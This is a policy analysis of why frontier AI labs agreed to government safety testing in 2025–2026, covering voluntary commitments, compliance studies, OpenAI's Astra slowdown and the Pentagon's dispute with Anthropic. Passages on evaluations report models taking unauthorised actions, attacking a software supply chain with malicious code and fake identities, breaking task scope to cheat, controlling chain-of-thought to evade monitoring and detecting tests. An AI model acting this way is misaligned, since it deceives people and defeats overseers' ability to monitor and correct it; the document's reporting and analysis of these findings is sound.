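Trump took a different approach from the one OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for. On 29 September 2026, after meeting him, the heads of leading AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories, but not Microsoft.

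The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give their oversight staff enough power to prevent hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on each company's controls. These promises mainly cover audits and internal management, so they do not replace the separate framework for government testing.

The White House announced no way to enforce the pact. Trump called it "morally binding", and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes him comparing it to a constitution. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start. Londono (2026) saw it as a largely positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute.

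Meanwhile, senators were negotiating a much tougher bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. The draft would require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in court. Like OpenAI's blueprint, the draft would override state laws. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not agreed on who should run the tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

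The table compares the main proposals of 2026.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | Would evaluation be mandatory? | Could the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with private auditors and assessors | Yes, once CAISI was ready | No |
| Anthropic, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | Yes | Yes, in some versions |
| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded standards body | Not at first | Not at first |
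| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent auditors | Yes | The sponsors' summary mentions no such power |
| Senate draft, September | Undecided | Under negotiation | Yes |
| Joint Commitment, September | Outside assessors | No | No |

None of the mandatory proposals seems to have become federal law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

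The Democrats who won Congress in November may be more supportive of binding rules. In October, one of them circulated the draft law that would make it easier to sue AI developers. But Trump still opposed federal legislation at the end of September, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Lehane expected a national law in early 2027, when the new Congress meets.

### Why did OpenAI change its position?

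One possibility is that OpenAI's leaders became more worried. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and in August the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. Real alarm should lead a lab to spend its own money on safety and to support rules that would hurt it. The pause fits this prediction, but Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, while executives pushed for faster testing.

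Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, offered the more cynical reading that OpenAI could advertise its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking, then take credit for slowing them down. But OpenAI could have done this without asking for new laws, so publicity can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI might also want to burden its competitors. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from a cost that falls on its whole industry if the cost hurts its rivals more. Suppose mandatory testing costs every lab $40 million a year. This is 0.2% of sales for a leader that sells $20 billion a year, but 8% for a challenger that sells $500 million. If the challenger has to raise its prices and the leader's sales grow by 0.5% as a result, the leader sells $100 million more. At a 50% profit margin, that adds $50 million in profit,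 so the leader is $10 million better off after paying for testing.

The cost of a mandate, M, would then be negative in the decision rule based on Ball and Frazier's argument. A lab in this position would lose money by preventing the mandate, so it would volunteer for testing only if it had another reason, such as protecting its reputation.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed exempting small developers, which is not what we would expect from a lab trying to burden as many rivals as possible. Anthropic's rules would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Institute for Security and Technology still worries that the tests would act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to join the leaders. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems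 that have not had a recognised safety evaluation. Any rival that avoided testing would then lose some valuable customers.

The two labs differ over open models, which compete with theirs on price. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all capable models, open or closed, but denies ever seeking to ban open ones, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models and argued that most of them compete on cost rather than at the frontier. If OpenAI's main aim had been to hurt cheaper competitors, it would probably have taken Amodei's position.

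It is also hard to tell whether a lab that supports mandatory testing is sincere or self-interested, because a lab that feared an unsafe race would want its rivals to face the same rules. One Google DeepMind employee doubted that voluntary restraint would spread, and asked whether xAI would ever slow down by choice. A lab's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's proposal to tie fines to global revenue comes closest to this, since the largest labs would pay the most.

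Perhaps the rules would burden the leading labs little because they already do most of what the rules require. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, notes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The requests she describes include a mandatory check of a model's alignment before deployment. OpenAI had just introduced a similar check for its Astra model, before wider use inside the company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern in the states, where modest bills that copied industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed.

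This explanation predicts that labs will resist any duty to do more than they already do. It fits OpenAI's June blueprint fairly well, since the company already gave its models to CAISI and the agency would gain no power to stop a launch. It fits Anthropic badly, because the company suggested creating a clear power to block unsafe models, which no federal agency had.

OpenAI's most consistent goal has been overriding state law. It asked for this in March 2025, while offering voluntary testing, and again in June 2026, while asking for a mandate. Lehane did not repeat the request in his September post, though he referred Congress to the blueprint that contains it. If this were OpenAI's main aim, the company would presumably reject any federal mandate that left state laws in place, but Congress has not yet forced it to choose.

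OpenAI's support for state bills does not rule out this explanation. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) calls Lehane's campaign in the states a "backup strategy", adopted because the industry's efforts in Washington were failing. If states copy one another's laws, labs face something close to a single national standard anyway.

Other supporters of binding rules dislike exchanging state laws for federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) considered the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. In a letter to the Senate with 19 other organisations, ARI (2026) asked for binding standards set by the government and for states to keep the right to go further.

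Finally, OpenAI may have decided that a law was coming and that it should help write it. Suppose a harsh law would cost a lab $1 billion and a mild one $200 million. If the lab backs the mild law, that law has a 75% chance of passing and the harsh one has none, so the expected cost is $150 million. If the lab stays out of the debate and the harsh law has a 10% chance of passing, the expected cost is $100 million, so the lab opposes all regulation. If that chance rises to 30%, the expected cost of staying out is $300 million, and the lab asks for a mandate even though it likes regulation no better than before.

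The timing fits this explanation well. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, when Trump officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI changed course. OpenAI published its blueprint in June. After Meta's incident in August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter arguing that the country could not wait for a more consequential incident before setting federal testing standards. The following month, OpenAI wanted Congress to act at once.

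If the explanation is right, OpenAI will also try to soften tougher bills and will lose interest if the threat fades. Three weeks before OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, Lehane wrote that industry standards should add to mandatory rules, not replace them, so signing it may not show a loss of interest. A better test will be how OpenAI responds if a bill that would allow models to be blocked comes close to passing.

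### Where the preference for voluntary testing breaks down

Ball and Frazier claim that labs volunteer for testing to avoid a mandate. This fits OpenAI's conduct up to August 2025 very well, since the company put that exchange in writing. The simple version of the claim doesn't fit its conduct from June 2026, when OpenAI was asking for compulsory government evaluation while President Trump was offering a voluntary arrangement. If OpenAI had only wanted to keep testing voluntary, it would have praised Trump's order and asked for nothing more.

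The claim was always weaker for Anthropic, which accepted voluntary testing in August 2024, the same month Amodei cautiously favoured a mandatory state law. Anthropic has since asked for stricter rules than OpenAI has. Google's position is closer to what Ball and Frazier would expect, although Hassabis treats voluntary testing as a trial period for formal rules.

A narrower version of the claim, that labs will accept a compulsory test but not a government veto over their products, fits OpenAI's blueprint but not Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's, CAISI would test every leading model, but the company would still decide when to launch. Anthropic is willing to let a regulator or a court stop a release.

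## Do labs keep to voluntary testing when it costs them something?

Signing a testing agreement costs a lab very little, so a signature is weak evidence of why the lab signed. In the worked example based on Ball and Frazier's argument, testing was worth $66 million to the lab. A lab with those incentives would accept a test that cost $40 million but refuse one that cost $70 million, perhaps through delays to a major launch. A lab that cared about safety for its own sake might accept both. Both labs would accept cheap tests, so their responses to expensive ones are better evidence of their motives.

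A lab can also reduce the burden of testing without refusing it. It can hand over the model after launch, allow only a few days, withhold the version without safeguards, or ignore the results. To judge whether a lab keeps to voluntary testing, we need to know whether evaluators got the model before release, whether they had enough time and access to find serious problems, and whether the lab changed or delayed anything because of what they found.

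### How companies scored on their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises. It covers eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House, 15 of them in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The study turns these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored each company on every question, using only evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

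The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The forum publishes technical advice that may have helped its members, but the study can't show that membership made them keep their promises. All six (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) had also signed in the first round, and they are large companies with the resources to write many safety documents.

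Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need in order to copy a model. The study's summary gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among 11 companies that scored zero but has full marks in a table.

The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%, but many got full marks automatically because they made no image or sound models. Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Securing model weights is expensive and attracts few customers, so the scores fit the idea that companies keep the promises that suit them. The scores also fit a more innocent explanation, which is that companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret from thieves who might steal the weights.

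A company with a low score may have taken steps it did not disclose, since only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A high score can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

The study contains even less about government testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues did not score how early the labs provided their models or what they did with the results.

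### When evaluators got the models

The early record was poor. Leading labs backed government testing at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but Politico reported the following April that the UK AI Safety Institute was struggling to get models before release. OpenAI and Meta had not provided any, while Google DeepMind had given some early access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea that was very difficult to implement. The labs had endorsed a general principle at Bletchley but had not publicly promised to submit every model, so it is hard to say they broke a specific commitment.

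Access improved later in 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They published both sets of results and warned that they had limited time for the tests.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, calling the release experimental. It published a short report about three weeks later, and a fuller one at the end of April that mentioned outside testers without naming them. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies had agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders helped to assess their models. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

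The Seoul promise required companies to disclose any government role but did not require them to have one, so Google could have broken it while cooperating fully with evaluators. But the dispute shows that a lab can avoid a delay without openly refusing anything, by calling a release experimental and making the model available before finishing the safety report. In November 2025, Google said it had given the UK institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

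By May 2026, five companies had testing agreements with CAISI. Doolpa's *CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment AI Testing Deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026) described them as all five major American frontier labs, a count that included Microsoft but not Meta.

Evaluators also got deeper access. In July 2026, the UK institute tested versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the public could not buy, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In 10 of 122 attempts at one exercise, the models took the unauthorised actions described earlier.

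After the institute made the incident public, OpenAI still gave it access to its next flagship model, Astra, before releasing the model on 3 September. That access included Astra's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is some of the best evidence that a lab will keep to voluntary testing after a test has embarrassed it. But OpenAI was still explaining its breach of Hugging Face, so a refusal would have looked especially bad.

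The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, includes a warning from the UK institute that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis of whether people could monitor Astra. The institute did not finish testing how Astra might evade monitoring during long tasks. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra. If the tests began after that, evaluators had less than four weeks.

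### What labs changed after a government test

Labs have fixed flaws that government evaluators found. CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for the user, and later attacked the released product to look for weaknesses. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An attacker who combined them could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

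The fix helped users, but it demanded little of OpenAI. ChatGPT Agent was already on sale, and a day of engineering work is a much smaller burden than a month's delay. The case also shows why testing before release matters, because customers were using the product while it still had the flaws.

Anthropic described a more expensive change in September 2025. CAISI and the UK institute had tested several versions of the filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping with biological weapons, and had found a way around them that worked for many different requests. Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that method. The UK institute also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards that year, some of which led to engineering fixes.

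The table compares what labs have made public about government testing of some major models.

| Model and launch | Government tester | When it tested the model | Changes the lab reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None named in the first reports | Not stated in those reports | None |
| Llama 4 (Meta), April 2025 | None named | Not applicable | None |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Before and after launch | Restructured safeguards |
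| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | CAISI | Early access, then attacks on the released product | Fixed two security flaws |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | UK AISI | Before launch | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI | Before launch | None reported alongside the findings |

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most about what government evaluators found, while Google has mostly confirmed that tests took place. xAI has a shorter record because it signed with CAISI almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that reports no changes may have made some without disclosing them, or its evaluators may have found nothing serious.

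No lab seems to have said publicly that a finding from a voluntary government test made it postpone a release. The closest case is the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but the White House had asked for that limit, so OpenAI was responding more to political pressure than to a test result.

Labs have also narrowed releases on their own initiative. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decided independently to reserve their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted users. Restricting access loses a lab some sales, but it also gives the lab a premium product for security companies.

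### Why OpenAI slowed down Astra

OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra in August 2026 is the clearest example of a lab making a large sacrifice for safety, though a government test does not seem to have prompted it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI based this conclusion on its own tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The announcement mentions government testing only as a planned next step.

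Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company gave the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons. The new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and monitoring models during training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run them.

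The large training run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release. Only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first. The post credits internal tests and experts, and does not mention a government test.

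The UK institute may still have had an indirect influence. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, notes that the institute's report on the July incident came out shortly before OpenAI's announcement. The report gave OpenAI another reason to worry about models acting without permission, though OpenAI had already learned to worry about this from a much more damaging experience with Hugging Face.

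A rule that OpenAI had written for itself mattered more. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI gave up nothing by making this promise when it first published the framework in 2023, because no model was close to the critical level. Keeping the promise in 2026 meant a costly delay to Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also shut down the unnamed, unreleased model that had helped to breach Hugging Face.

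But a lab largely controls its own rules. OpenAI decides when a model has crossed a threshold and which safeguards are good enough, and it can rewrite the framework. Since 2025 the framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI did not announce that it was using this exception for Astra.

The slowdown is also consistent with self-interest. After the Hugging Face breach, another would have made OpenAI look reckless and strengthened the case for harsh regulation. Delaying Astra by a few weeks may have been better for the company than taking that risk. John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that labs had repeatedly shown they could not be left to police themselves. He pointed out that they had called for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not adopted them.

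In late September, OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns from OpenAI's own researchers. The delay came more than two months after the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's caution outlasted the first wave of bad publicity. In both cases, people inside the company raised the concerns. Ball and Frazier's argument is about outside testing, so these delays support it only indirectly, by showing that a lab will sometimes postpone a release to avoid an incident.

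### Who decides what the public hears

The public usually reads about a government test in a document the lab controls, so the lab can put a good result in the launch announcement and a bad one deep in a long report.

OpenAI released Astra while the UK institute was still investigating alarming behaviour it had found in the model. The institute had given Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 attempts (12%), Astra attacked the software supply chain by tampering with code that other people's programs rely on. For example, it wrote malicious code for an outside project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra still attacked the supply chain in 2 of 500 attempts. No real systems were involved, and Astra often considered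 that it might be in a simulation, so it might behave better in reality.

OpenAI had run a different test, in which Astra could cheat at a hacking exercise by breaking into a system outside its task. Astra never tried, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56% of runs. OpenAI announced that result two days before launch. On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven key points, including that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. The list left out the institute's finding, which appears only in the full system card.

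Both results could be true, since the tests differed and a model can improve without becoming safe. The institute published no comparable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so its findings cannot show whether Astra was better or worse than the older model. But someone who read only the overview would not know that a government body had seen Astra attack outsiders in a test.

OpenAI did disclose some of the bad news, however. It acknowledged in the same overview that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, a problem the institute had also examined. Astra could control what it wrote in its chain of thought in 93% of the institute's samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can control its written reasoning may be able to hide a plan from the people checking it. Publishing the institute's findings in the system card also gave critics and future plaintiffs evidence to use against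 OpenAI.

Evaluators can correct a one-sided account only if they are free to publish. The UK institute has published its own results, including a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute found the model to be one of the strongest it had tested for hacking. That finding is partly favourable to OpenAI, because hacking skill is impressive as well as dangerous. A report that a lab's safeguards had failed would better test whether the lab tolerates criticism.

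Officials have paused CAISI's public reports, and private evaluators can also face limits on what they publish. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to check for secrets, because it had shared sensitive information with METR. But a lab with that power could also remove an embarrassing conclusion without readers being able to tell.

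Even an evaluator that needs no permission to publish has a reason to be tactful, because a lab that disliked a harsh report could give the evaluator less time with the next model, or a more restricted version. The UK institute took this risk when it made the July incident public.

### A clean result from a weak test

A rushed test can protect a lab's reputation almost as well as a thorough one if the public cannot tell them apart. Suppose 20% of new models have a serious flaw, and a thorough test finds it in 90% of the flawed models while a rushed test finds it in only 20%.

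| | Chance that the model has a serious flaw |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| After a thorough test finds nothing | 2% |
| After a rushed test finds nothing | 17% |

We learn almost nothing from a rushed test, but the lab can announce after it, just as it could after a thorough one, that government experts examined its model and found no serious flaw.

A self-interested lab might therefore prefer a rushed test. In the earlier worked example, a $40 million test left the lab $26 million better off. Suppose a rushed test costs only $20 million and prevents no incidents, but gives the lab the same protection from blame and the same political benefit. The lab then gains $60 million before costs and $40 million after them, which is $14 million more than it gained from the original test.

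The lab loses this advantage if people learn that the test was weak. A plaintiff could ask in court how long evaluators had and which version of the model they used. Evaluators can also state the limits of their work, as the UK institute did for Astra. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its chain of thought for only two of them. The model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested. Apollo therefore warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not strong evidence about Astra either way. OpenAI published these warnings in the system card but left them out of the seven-point overview.

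## What other motives could explain why labs agreed?

A lab might agree to government testing for reasons other than avoiding blame or regulation. It might want expertise that only governments have, hope to sell to the government, or fear what officials will do if it refuses. Some of the people who run labs may also worry about what their models can do.

Companies rarely admit to acting out of fear, so their public statements may not give their real reasons. When Anthropic signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, its co-founder Jack Clark emphasised technical help, saying the collaboration "leverages their wide expertise to rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". OpenAI's Jason Kwon emphasised who should set the standards, saying the institute had "a critical role to play in defining U.S. leadership" in responsible AI. That emphasis suited OpenAI's campaign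 that month against California's SB 1047.

NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements quotes only CAISI's director, Chris Fall, so it does not give any company's reasons for signing.

### Knowledge that only governments have

Labs struggle to measure some dangers because the relevant facts are secret. If a model explains how to build a nuclear weapon, only someone who knows the correct answer can judge whether the explanation would work, and most lab employees cannot legally see that information. Officials with security clearances can test the model in a classified setting and tell the lab how dangerous it is without revealing the secret. NIST says that experts from across government regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations.

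Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, is good evidence for this motive. The agency began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. The following year, Anthropic announced that they had jointly built a classifier to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic would have struggled to build the classifier alone. In early tests, it was right 96% of the time.

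The motive is weaker for tests of hacking ability, because the labs' own researchers are among the world's leading experts on what their models can do to software. It also depends on officials sharing what they find, which the June 2026 executive order requires only "as appropriate".

### Customers in government and business

Government contracts give labs an obvious reason to please officials. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI that had the same maximum value. But Google and xAI did not sign testing agreements with CAISI until ten months later, so a lab evidently did not need a testing agreement to win Pentagon work.

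The Pentagon and cloud companies also evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit described below. A lab that refused CAISI testing would still have to pass those evaluations to sell to the military.

However, the government's influence on sales goes well beyond its own contracts. Anthropic feared that losing its business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A lab might accept testing to stay on good terms with an important customer, even if no contract requires it.

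A government test may also help to sell a model to private companies. Few banks could test a model's hacking ability themselves, and some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". But a lab can't advertise a secret result. It also gets little sales value from testing a model it doesn't sell, and some of CAISI's first 40 evaluations were of models that had not been released by May 2026.

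Labs might still be able to advertise that they took part. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that officials who refused to publish the federal testing framework also planned a public event to promote it.

### Worry about the models, and copying rivals

A lab that was sincerely worried about its models should be willing to lose money over safety. Anthropic gave up Pentagon business in February 2026 because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably. The dispute was about how customers could use Claude, not about testing, but it suggests that Anthropic's leaders will lose business over some of their beliefs about safety.

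Anthropic also briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access, although Trump had denounced the company weeks earlier. It later committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Concern about the model would explain these steps, but so would a wish to repair relations with the White House. On 17 April, Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on Mythos.

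Employees may also push their companies towards testing. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a brief warning that the government's treatment of Anthropic would discourage professional debate about AI risks. Labs compete fiercely for researchers, so a chief executive who was not worried about safety might still accept testing to keep employees who cared about it.

Copying rivals could help explain why agreements come in groups. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on one day in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on one day in 2026. A lab that waits can see whether testing leaks secrets or delays its rivals' launches. But copying cannot explain why the first labs signed, and the others waited more than 20 months. Officials may also have simply chosen to announce each group's agreements together.

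### The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed about two months after the government showed how severely it could punish a lab. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude a supplier for security reasons. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

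Anthropic still refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, NASA and other agencies began removing Claude. The nuclear agency that had helped test Claude issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

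The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company challenged it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising them publicly. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before he declared it a danger. The day after he signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

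The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the other law. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

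On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

If Lin is right about the Pentagon's motive, a lab that quietly refuses a test might escape punishment. If the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing a condition that officials consider essential could cost the lab its government business, and judges might allow it. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling has left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

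A testing agreement did not protect Anthropic, which had signed one in 2024. Anthropic renegotiated that agreement during the dispute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But other labs could still conclude that refusing this administration would have serious consequences, and in the earlier worked example even a 1% risk of a severe punishment was enough to make a lab agree.

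### The request to let American agencies test first

Until September 2026, the labs' cooperation with the UK institute was some of the best evidence that they were not acting only out of fear, because Britain has much less power than Washington to punish an American company. Then the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

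Anthropic seems to have complied with the request, though it declined to comment on it. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. It said it was working with the US government to widen access.

OpenAI also declined to comment, and its response is less clear. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test the new models, but neither company had confirmed this. The official also said that testing in the US first was already policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before its launch on 3 September, so either American agencies had tested Astra first or the policy was applied less consistently than the official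 suggested.

The administration soon changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that labs could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

A lab that wanted the most outside testing would have preferred to use both governments' evaluators. Anthropic's apparent compliance suggests that, at least for a few weeks, it put the White House's wishes ahead of a second safety test. It may have agreed that a powerful hacking tool should reach American defenders first. It may also have complied out of fear, but it was suing the Pentagon at the time, so it was willing to defy the government on some matters.

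### How voluntary is the testing?

Labs can legally withdraw from the CAISI agreements at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. In practice, they had less freedom to refuse officials' requests by the summer of 2026. When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, it wanted to approve each customer's access, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). Officials reportedly thought the model was about as capable as the two Anthropic models that export controls had taken off the market two weeks earlier (GMX's *White House tells OpenAI to limit release of newest model*). OpenAI therefore had a recent example of what might happen if it refused.

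AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that, hours after OpenAI announced the limited launch, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. By July, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) was describing the administration as dictating which companies could use both labs' new models.

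Semafor found that companies the White House had not briefed on its secret voluntary framework might stay out because they knew too little about it. Their absence would not necessarily mean that they objected to testing.

The 2024 agreements were much closer to a free choice, because OpenAI and Anthropic signed before the export controls and the dispute with the Pentagon.

### Why did three more labs sign in May 2026?

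CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, one day after reports that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models. Those reports are unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because lawyers could hardly have negotiated agreements covering classified tests in a day. But the companies may have heard about the proposal before journalists did, so they could still have signed to forestall regulation.

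Anthropic had announced Mythos four weeks earlier, and this strengthened several motives. The model's hacking skills made a damaging incident easier to imagine and gave people who sincerely cared about safety a new reason to worry. They also made expert help from agencies that defend networks more valuable. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how Mythos helped turn a White House opposed to AI regulation into a would-be gatekeeper.

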